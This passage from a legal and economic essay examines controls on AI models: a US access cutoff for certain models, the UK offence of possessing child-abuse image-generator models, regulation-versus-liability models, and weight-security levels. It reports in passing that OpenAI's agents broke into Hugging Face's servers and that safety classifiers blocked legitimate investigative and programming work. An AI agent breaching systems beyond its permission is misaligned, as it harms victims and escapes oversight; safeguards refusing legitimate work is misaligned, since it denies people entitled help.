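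Licences can reduce such burdens for chips because a seller of data-centre hardware has relatively few customers and knows who they are. Anthropic could hardly apply for a separate licence for each of its foreign users. The annex to the letter of 26 June worked for Mythos 5 because that model's users were organisations that an official could list. The State of AI, citing Reuters, puts their number at more than 100. As a result, Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials may also have wanted to get Mythos 5 back to companies that defend important systems, but they could do so quickly only because they knew who those companies were.

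Checking nationality would have kept American customers online, and HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect citizenship data. Nationality checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans, but all users would give up some privacy, and the checks would not show what a user intended. A spy could pass by borrowing an American's account, and a Canadian dentist with no harmful intent would be blocked.

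Some of the harm continued after the order ended. The classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the US government also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Some European politicians called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed that Europe needed its own AI systems. If foreign customers respond by moving to models with published weights, the US government will not be able to cut off their access by giving an order to a company.

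## The British offence of possessing an image generator for child abuse material

In April 2026 the UK Parliament made it a crime to possess certain AI models. British law already banned child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones, but not the models that offenders had altered to produce them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

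Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales by adding section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The next two sections create nearly identical offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. None of the three took effect when the Act passed, and the government's legislation website still marked them as prospective in its August text of the Act.

Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. Some provisions began on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and several pornography offences began on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* mentions image generators under the heading of intimate-image abuse, so it probably means a separate offence in section 99 about tools for making fake nude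 pictures. As of early December, it is unclear whether police can charge anyone under section 46A.

### What prosecutors must prove

A person commits the offence by possessing a "thing" that is "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply one is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone who is sentenced to at least 12 months becomes subject to the rules for registered sex offenders.

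"Thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". A file of weights is information in electronic form, so it can count as a "thing" even if its holder has no software to run it. Parliament defined the images by referring to older statutes. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the law has covered realistic computer-made images since 1994, and that a 2009 Act added some images that don't look like photographs. The Scottish offence covers only the realistic category, so a model made only for drawings could be illegal in England and legal in Scotland.

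The government added the word "service" in March 2026. In the parliamentary debate (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the change because modern AI often runs in the cloud instead of on the user's hard drive. A company that runs such a service plainly supplies it, but it is much less clear that a subscriber possesses it. The American order on Fable 5 raised a similar doubt about whether using a model remotely is like having a copy.

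Companies can commit the offence too, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) points out, and directors who consent to or connive at it are also guilty. British nationals and British companies can commit it abroad, so a London firm can still commit the offence if it keeps the file on a server in another country.

Prosecutors don't have to prove what the accused meant to do with the generator. Someone who never runs it, or keeps it only out of curiosity, still possesses it.

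### The maker's purpose

The words "made or adapted for use" appeared earlier in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which bans carrying offensive weapons in public. The Act covers any article made or adapted for use for causing injury, and any article that its carrier intends to use that way. Courts treat a flick knife as made for injury, so prosecutors need not prove why someone was carrying it, but with a kitchen knife they have to prove that the carrier intended to hurt someone.

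Parliament left the intention category out of section 46A. The offence therefore doesn't cover a general-purpose image model, even if its holder hopes to misuse it, although creating an illegal image with it is a crime under the older law. If the holder alters a copy to make such images, that copy becomes a CSA image-generator, but everyone else's copies of the original remain lawful. BIS uses a comparable test when it exempts weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

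Section 46A has no exemption for developers who build image generators for child abuse material. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) is therefore too broad in stating that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", though this is correct for companies whose general-purpose models other people misuse.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who has campaigned on the subject since 2023, complained that ministers had narrowed her original proposal to cover only files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse, according to Hansard (2026). The word "exclusively" isn't in the Act, and a court need not read it in. If someone adapts a model to make both lawful pornography and child sexual abuse images, the lawful purpose doesn't cancel the unlawful one. In contrast, BIS's exemption for recommender systems explicitly requires exclusive use.

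Kidron's larger complaint was that the offence does not cover most service providers, even though people can also make CSA images with general-purpose models. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who supported her, called the purpose-built models "the tip of the iceberg" and said the others were doing the damage, according to Hansard. Kidron wanted providers of online services, including AI models, to assess the risk that people would use them to make CSA images and to agree within 14 days on steps to reduce any risk they found. Providers outside the existing online safety regime could have faced penalties of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Ministers replied that the proposal duplicated that regime, which they planned to extend to more AI services. The House of Lords rejected the proposal by 145 votes to 121.

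Ministers were right to keep the possession offence narrow. If it covered every model that somebody could misuse, the many people who use image software for work or as a hobby would become suspects. But Kidron's amendment would have put duties only on providers, so protecting innocent holders was no reason to vote against it.

### Merged models and add-on files

The test is harder to apply when a model is made from several others. Suppose a hobbyist merges ten models from a public website to get better landscapes, and one of them, unknown to her, is a CSA image-generator. The merged model may keep some of its ability to generate abuse images. A rule based on descent, like the American definition of a smallpox derivative, might cover the merged model, and so might a rule based on what it can do. On the better reading of section 46A, the merged model is lawful because she made it for landscapes,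 but she would still need a defence for possessing the illegal model that went into it.

If she had known about the illegal model and merged it to disguise it, the result would be a generator made for the forbidden use, however little it resembled the original. Two files with identical weights could therefore differ in legal status because their makers had different aims. A later holder, who sees only the file, may be unable to tell whether it is illegal. Prosecutors have to prove the maker's purpose, though not the holder's. They could use the name and description under which the file circulated, records of how it was trained, or expert evidence about what it is mainly good for. Purpose is also hard to prove when somebody removes a model's content filters and says he did so only because he objected to them.

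The offence is easier to apply to add-ons, which are small files that change how a larger model behaves when the two run together. An add-on can't produce an image alone, but the offence covers things made for "facilitating" the creation of CSA images, so an add-on made for that purpose qualifies without the larger model. The add-on leaves the larger model's file unchanged, so a person who deletes the add-on can lawfully keep the model. A court might treat the two files as one adapted thing while they are set up to work together, but prosecutors would rarely need that argument because possessing the add-on is already an offence.

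### Proving that you didn't know

A person accused of possessing, supplying or offering a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Nobody can tell from a model's weights why its maker trained it, so the circumstances will usually matter more than the file's contents. A person has much less cause to suspect a file with a neutral name on a mainstream website than one with an explicit description.

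The defence isn't available to people who make or adapt a generator. That is fair, because someone who adapts a tool for a particular use is likely to know what that use is.

American law puts the burden of proof on the prosecution instead. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), decided six months after *Staples*, the Supreme Court considered a statute that punished anyone who "knowingly" ships or receives a sexually explicit film of a minor. Grammatically, "knowingly" seemed to apply only to the shipping and receiving. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, rejected that reading because it would convict a courier who delivered a sealed box marked "film", or a new tenant who stored the previous tenant's unopened post. He held that prosecutors must prove the accused knew that the film was sexually explicit and that a performer was a minor. He thought a stricter rule on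 age was reasonable for the makers of such films, who meet the performers and can check. Justice Scalia, dissenting, objected that the Court had rewritten the statute.

Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the accused honestly and reasonably did not know what a file was. It must acquit under *X-Citement Video*, because that chance is a reasonable doubt, but it must convict under section 46A, read literally, because the accused has to show that ignorance was more likely than not. Section 46A is still much more lenient than English firearms law, which gave the men with the supposed torch no such defence.

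English judges might lighten the holder's burden of proof. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man said he didn't know that the bag he was carrying contained cocaine, and the drugs statute required him to "prove" it. Most of the Law Lords thought that human rights law allowed them to read "prove" as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue, which prosecutors would then have to disprove. But this reading did not decide the case, Lambert's offence carried a possible life sentence, and courts have accepted a full reversal of the burden under other statutes. The five-year maximum for the image-generator offence is short enough that a court could accept a full reversal here too, although a holder will often struggle to prove that he had no suspicions about a file's origins.

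An American legislature might not be able to copy the possession offence. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court held in October, in *United States v. Anderegg*, that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person. Judge John Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. A defendant will argue that if the Constitution protects possession of the image, it also protects possession of the model. The government could reply that the ruling does not cover many of these models because, as the Home Office factsheet states, they reproduce the likeness of real children.

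### Copies that nobody asked for

A person who receives a generator without asking for it has a separate defence to possession. They must prove that neither they nor anyone acting for them requested it, and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The defence is available even if they knew what they had received, and gives them a little time to delete it or call the police.

The holder's own computer makes many unrequested copies. Web browsers, for example, save the pages they display in a folder called a cache so that those pages load faster next time. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court quashed a conviction for possessing pictures in a cache because prosecutors had not shown that the accused knew his computer was keeping them. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that someone who has deleted an image and can't retrieve it no longer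 possesses it. A technician with recovery software might therefore still possess a deleted file when an ordinary user would not.

American judges have made a similar distinction. In 2006 a federal appeals court in California upheld Stuart Romm's conviction over cached images because he knew about the cache and could control what was in it. Later that year, in *United States v. Kuchinski*, the same court refused to count cached files toward the defendant's sentence because he did not know they existed.

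In *R v Okoro* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that, for images, prosecutors must first prove that the accused knew there was a file, and only then must the accused prove ignorance of what it was. If courts treat model files the same way, an administrator who doesn't know that the backup system has made a second copy of a model would not possess that copy. An administrator who knows that the system copies everything on the network would probably possess all of it, and would have to prove that they had no reason to suspect it included a generator.

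The two defences leave a gap. Suppose a student downloads a folder of fifty models and discovers the next day that one is a CSA image-generator. He can no longer claim ignorance, and because he asked for the folder, it isn't clear that he was "sent" the file without a request. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*, the Ministry of Justice regards possession as a continuing act under the Act's pornography offences. On that view, he starts committing an offence as soon as he understands what he has. If he keeps the file for an hour to hand it to the police, he can say he did so to help investigate a crime. If he spends the hour wondering what to do, he avoids conviction only if a court interprets "sent" generously or nobody prosecutes.

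### Networks and websites

Internet companies have protections of their own. A network operator commits no offence by carrying a user's data if it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the contents. Brief automatic storage during transmission is also protected. So are temporary copies that speed up later delivery, provided the company promptly removes them when it knows that the original has gone or that a court has ordered its removal.

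A company that stores files for its users, such as a website where people share models, is protected if it did not know that a file was a generator when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it on finding out. This is easier to satisfy than the ordinary ignorance defence, because the company can qualify even if it had cause to suspect the file. The Act also doesn't say that the company must "prove" its ignorance, although English courts sometimes make the accused prove an exception even without that word. A website therefore doesn't need to examine every upload to avoid prosecution under section 46A, but it can't safely ignore a credible report that a file is a generator.

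The storage protection doesn't cover files from users who act under the company's authority or control. A cloud backup business can rely on it when a customer uploads a generator, but an employer whose staff member saves one to the office server would have to use the general defences.

### Good reasons and permission to test

A few purposes excuse possessing, making or adapting a generator. The accused has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. Members of the intelligence services have a defence for their official functions, as do people working for or assisting Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work.

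The crime-prevention defence isn't limited to police officers, so a researcher building a detection tool could use it, but a historian or journalist probably couldn't. PCB Byrne notes that the pornography offences in the same Act have a broader "legitimate reason" defence. The older English offence of possessing indecent images of children has one too. A journalist with a good reason might therefore be allowed to keep an illegal image but not the model that made it. One justification for this difference is that a model can produce new images indefinitely, but a jury could consider that when deciding whether a reason was legitimate.

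Parliament also gave ministers a power to authorise testing. Even before section 46A existed, developers who tested an ordinary model's safeguards could produce an illegal image if the safeguards failed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. According to the Home Office factsheet, ministers can also permit organisations to possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do. This works like a licence, since an official considers the tester's purpose beforehand and the tester doesn't have to persuade a jury of it later.

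Ministers had apparently not used their power to authorise testers by early August. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packageable things* then listed four sets of regulations under the Act, all about lists of people barred from police work. Unless ministers authorise testers before section 46A takes effect, a charity that examines a generator will have to rely on the crime-prevention defence and carry the burden of proving it.

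## When binding the item does more good than testing intent

A government can control a dangerous activity in advance, or it can hold people liable after they cause harm. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice depends mainly on four things: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

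By these tests, a loose roof tile is a matter for the courts. The homeowner can see the tile when an official can't, and can usually pay for the damage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. When model weights are stolen, the company that lost them may also understand the danger better than any official, but a thief could use them to do more damage than the company could pay for, and the victims might never find out which model the thief used.

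Item-bound controls regulate in advance. Purpose tests only partly resemble liability after harm, because police can arrest a plotter who hasn't hurt anyone yet. But investigators usually have to infer intent from conduct, so they often discover it late. A holder who was harmless when he got the item may also change his mind, sell it or lose it to a thief.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) sets out part of this argument mathematically. A party spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best spending minimises x + p(x)h. A party that faces only liability pays damages only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h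 and y.

Suppose a laboratory has $50 million in assets, the theft of its weights would cause $1 billion of harm to other people, and there is a 40 percent chance that the victims would trace the harm and sue. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) The laboratory's expected liability for a theft is 40 percent of $50 million, or $20 million. A $1 million security upgrade that cut the chance of theft by one percentage point would save the public $10 million on average but reduce the laboratory's expected liability by only $200,000. The laboratory also wants to protect its trade secrets, but it has no reason to spend more on that than the secrets are worth to it.

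Regulation avoids this problem because the laboratory must meet a standard before it can operate. In Shavell's basic model, though, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk parties then spend too much on precautions and high-risk parties too little. Regulation does better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, parties have few assets, or they all pose similar risks. Liability adds nothing to regulation if it gives parties only a very weak incentive, but if the incentive is fairly strong, the best policy is to use both. The regulator then sets a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskiest parties to do more.

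Shavell was writing about accidents, but his model suits weights well because a theft is partly an accident for the company that suffers it. A careless laboratory that hopes to cure cancer would pass any purpose test, and a thief could still steal its weights. The model applies less directly to someone who wants to cause harm, but keeping the item away from that person still does more good than threatening punishment. No court can impose a penalty that matches an attack on thousands of people, and an attacker who expects to die may not care about the penalty.

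Regulation can cost more to enforce than negligence law. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that inspectors ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed, while a court in a negligence case examines the defendant's behaviour only after an accident. If 1,000 companies hold an item and 1 percent of them have an accident each year, inspectors have to visit 1,000 sites but courts have to examine only ten. This is a good reason to leave small accidents to the courts, but a poor reason to wait for the theft of a dangerous file, which nobody can recall once it is stolen.

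### The price of a simple definition

An inspector can usually tell that a company has a listed chip and no licence much more easily than a jury can tell what the company meant to do with it. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to work out when that simplicity is worth having. He distinguishes laws by whether officials decide what is required before or after people act. Officials set a rule beforehand, for instance by requiring a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Under a standard, such as a ban on quantities that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, a court works out the details afterwards.

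Rules generally cost more to write, while standards cost more each time a court applies them or a company pays a lawyer to predict the court's decision. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $50,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper at the 184th case. If technology changes so fast that the agency has to spend the $10 million again every year, the rule has to cover more than 200 cases a year to remain cheaper. BIS has rewritten its chip rules several times since 2022, but there are enough chip sales that a rule is probably still worth the cost. A rule listing specialised models that only a dozen laboratories hold might not be.

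Officials can make a rule as detailed as they like, so they can respond to the common complaint that rules catch too much or too little. Kaplow therefore separates how detailed a law is from when officials decide what it requires. BIS added detail to its chip rule when it began measuring performance density as well as computing power. But more detail helps only if the holder can check it, and someone who downloads a model can't see how it was trained.

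A purpose test can also be written as a rule, as in BIS's exemption for chips used "exclusively" in recommender systems. Kaplow's argument therefore supports settling the details in advance, but it supports controlling the item regardless of intent only where the item is easier to describe in advance than the forbidden purpose.

### Weighing the malicious against the blameless

The main considerations fit into a simple model. Suppose M malicious people hold an item or want to, and each would do harm worth H. Another N people want it for blameless reasons. An item-bound rule prevents a share a of the harm and costs each blameless person c, in licence fees, delays or lost work. An intent rule prevents a share b and, for now, costs the blameless nothing. Society's total loss is M × H × (1 − a) + N × c under the item-bound rule and M × H × (1 − b) under the intent rule. The item-bound rule is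 therefore better when

M × H × (a − b) > N × c.

Suppose a file has 1,000 holders. One is malicious and would do $1 billion of harm, while the other 999 are blameless and would each lose $200,000 under an item-bound rule. If that rule prevents 70 percent of the harm and an intent rule prevents 20 percent, the item-bound rule prevents an extra $500 million of harm at a cost of about $200 million. If somebody leaks the file and the item-bound rule then prevents only 25 percent, the extra harm prevented falls to $50 million while the cost stays the same, so the intent rule is better. The two rules are equally good when the item-bound rule prevents about 40 percent of the harm.

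Whether the item-bound rule is worth having depends heavily on how many blameless holders there are for each malicious one. At the original 70 percent, it is worth having if it costs each of the 999 blameless holders less than about $500,000. With a million blameless holders, the limit would be about $500 each. A licence that a virus laboratory could easily afford might be far too expensive to require of everyone who downloads a popular model.

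M can also be an expected number. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the malicious holder exists, the expected gain is $50 million and the rule isn't worth its cost. But if that person could do $100 billion of harm, the expected gain is $5 billion. Two people who agree about everything except the worst case can therefore reach opposite conclusions. A large enough H can justify almost any cost to the blameless, but only if the item-bound rule prevents at least slightly more harm than the intent rule.

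The model leaves out the costs of an intent rule to blameless holders, who may fear that a court will misjudge them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that when courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation discourages firms from useful activity, and that clear safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk. If fear of misjudgement costs each blameless holder $50,000 under the intent rule, the extra cost of the item-bound rule falls from about $200 million to about $150 million.

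Restricting blameless holders can itself lead to harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used models with published weights to investigate. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken its work for an attack and blocked it. A ban on published models would have made the break-in harder to investigate, and this must be weighed against the harm the ban would prevent. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a July letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. Some of them profit from published models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument.

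The inequality also treats the conviction of an innocent person as just another harm to be weighed, which anyone who shares Hart's objection to strict liability will reject. It works best for comparing licence requirements and fines, and is much less suitable for deciding whom to imprison.

### How the risk grows with each copy

The share of harm that an item-bound rule prevents depends heavily on whether the item stays where the rule requires. For a file, one leak can be enough to defeat the rule. If each of n holders has a 1 percent chance of leaking the file in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table also shows the chance over five years and the results for a yearly risk of 10 percent per holder.

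| Holders | One year at 1% each | Five years at 1% a year each | One year at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.2% | 41.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

These figures hold only if each holder's chance of a leak is unaffected by leaks elsewhere. If all 500 kept the file on the same storage system and the whole risk came from flaws in that system, they would leak together or not at all, and the yearly chance of any leak would be 1 percent instead of 99.3 percent. A shared system is still dangerous, because attackers have much more reason to look for a flaw that exposes all 500 copies.

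Attackers also choose their targets. If 49 holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking and one careless holder has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the careless holder, so further improvements by the other 49 would reduce it very little. If the main threat is a spy agency that can attack only ten companies a year, each holder's risk should fall as the number of holders rises, so the total risk would grow more slowly than in the table.

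Combining the leak arithmetic with the cost model gives a limit on how many organisations can hold a copy before the item-bound rule does worse than testing intent. Suppose again that 999 blameless people each lose $200,000, mostly because the government refuses them a copy, and that only approved organisations keep one. The item-bound rule prevents 70 percent of the harm if nothing leaks and 25 percent if something does. For simplicity, assume that any leak happens at the start of the year. The item-bound rule is then better as long as the chance of a leak is below about two-thirds. If each approved holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking its copy, there can be up to 109 holders, but if the chance is 10 percent, there can be only ten. A government that licenses many copies can therefore undermine its own control, even if every licensee is honest.

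### How secure the weights are

Nobody knows the true leak rate for frontier weights, but RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described 38 ways to steal them and five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker. It estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 percent chance. These estimates cover one type of attack and are not yearly theft rates, but they suggest that no single leak rate applies to every attacker.

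The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify the report, which cited two people familiar with the matter (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state such as China (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

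Anthropic had already conceded much of this in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's 186-page document, explains that Anthropic's protections aim to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with newly discovered attack methods. Anthropic says that no leading developer has reached that higher standard. Its measures include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The company redacted its caveats about six of the ten measures it lists, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

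The blogger also describes an incident in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for about two weeks, but they did not reach the weights. The incident is weak evidence about the risk of theft, but it shows that people can gain unauthorized access through a developer's suppliers. Counting only the companies that store the weights may therefore understate the number of places where security can fail.

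Anthropic expects the danger of weight theft to grow, partly because of other controls. When developers check customers more closely and make models harder to copy from their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. A government that restricts foreign access to a model, as the US did with Fable 5, may therefore make that model's weights more likely to leak.

A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without theft. Foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations with American models to use for distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Companies can ban suspicious accounts, but these conversations come from legitimate ones. The methods used to build models can leak too, and RAND notes in another report that they are far harder to contain than weights because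 they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Even perfect security for the weights would therefore prevent well under 100 percent of the harm.

The other inputs are mostly guesses. A government could count the developers with frontier weights fairly easily and ask them what new security measures would cost, but it can't count the people who would use stolen weights for an attack. Estimates of the harm those people could do range from trivial to catastrophic. For chips, even the amount of smuggling is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. The model is therefore more useful for finding out which disagreement matters than for producing an answer in dollars.

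### Strict duties for the first holder

A legislature could apply different tests to different holders. It could impose strict security duties on the developer that first holds the weights, and punish later holders only if they knew, or were aware of a high probability, that their copy had got out unlawfully.

The strict part should apply to the developer, which knows it has the file and can hire security staff, and which an inspector can visit before anything goes wrong. These duties could now be specific. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders, designed for companies to put in place within six to twelve months. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have published a first version of a standard for the highest level, which is meant to protect against the most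 capable states, though they claim only that such security "could plausibly thwart" them. A developer that lacked a required control would pay a fine whether or not it had noticed the gap.

Later holders vary much more. An employee who copies the weights and sells them knows what they are, so a knowledge test is enough to convict him. A student who downloads the same file, mislabeled as something else, would rightly go free. A broker who buys it cheaply and is careful not to ask where it came from would be caught if the statute used BIS's definition of knowledge, which covers deliberate avoidance of the facts. Cloud companies are harder to deal with, because a knowledge test gives them a reason not to look at what they store. The legislature could require them to check uploads against the fingerprints of known stolen models, but that would catch only unaltered copies. The scheme would not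 punish a foreign intelligence service, so any protection against one has to come from the developer's duties.

Those duties are worth their cost only if leaks are likely or harmful enough. Suppose five developers each spend $20 million a year on extra security, which halves their risk of a leak. If each developer's risk was 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one leak falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, and the $100 million is well spent only if a leak would do more than about $4.1 billion of harm. That threshold drops to about $550 million if each developer's risk was 10 percent, because the chance of at least one leak then falls from 41 to about 23 percent. Rosen warns that tighter security could also slow research, which would raise both thresholds.

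The hardest question is what should happen to a developer that has every required control and still loses its weights to a foreign state. Making it pay for all the harm would probably bankrupt it, and by Shavell's reasoning the threat wouldn't make it take enough care. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes remove liability and sometimes only reduce it. Reducing it seems better here, because if reaching RAND's third level were a complete defence, no developer would have a legal reason to aim for the fourth, even though its own engineers might know where it was vulnerable.

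The legislature could instead require anyone who holds dangerous weights to have enough money to pay for any harm that results. Shavell (2005) examines such minimum asset requirements as a response to people who take too many risks because they couldn't pay for an accident. But a requirement high enough to matter would exclude a university that could keep the weights safely, and a government-backed front company would meet it easily. Checking the holder's security directly is fairer and more useful.

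### Licences that lapse on publication

A licence requirement for weights could also end once the weights become public, which is roughly how BIS already treats published encryption code. In the example above, a leak made the item-bound rule worse than the intent rule. If the requirement lapsed, honest companies would not have to apply for permission to use a file that criminals can download.

The law would have to specify what counts as publication. If a developer lawfully posts its weights for everyone, the case for ending the licence requirement is strong. If a foreign agency steals the weights and keeps them to itself, the requirement can no longer stop that agency, but it should stay in force because it still helps keep the model from terrorists and criminals. The decision is harder if a thief posts the weights online, because continuing to require a licence from everyone would achieve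 little, but ending all controls would reward the thief's customers.

A reasonable compromise would end the licence requirement for people who use the public copy, while the theft and any sale by the thief would stay illegal. The developer would still have to secure anything that hadn't leaked, such as a stronger version of the model. The government would also need to announce that the licence requirement had ended, since a company can't easily tell whether an anonymous upload is the genuine file.

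Some light duties could still be worthwhile after a model's weights leak. In the example, a rule that prevents only 25 percent of the harm is still worth having if it costs each blameless holder less than about $50,000. The largest models need many chips, so a government could drop the licence but require big data centres to report customers who use the leaked model for cyberattacks. This would do nothing about a model small enough to run on a home computer.

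If the licence requirement lapses once weights are published, a company that dislikes applying for export licences could escape the control by publishing its weights. Companies that earn their money from chips or advertising might do this, as might companies backed by a government that wants the model to spread. To prevent this, the legislature would have to review dangerous models before their first publication. The review would need a firm deadline and access to the courts to meet the free-speech objections that defeated the encryption rules.
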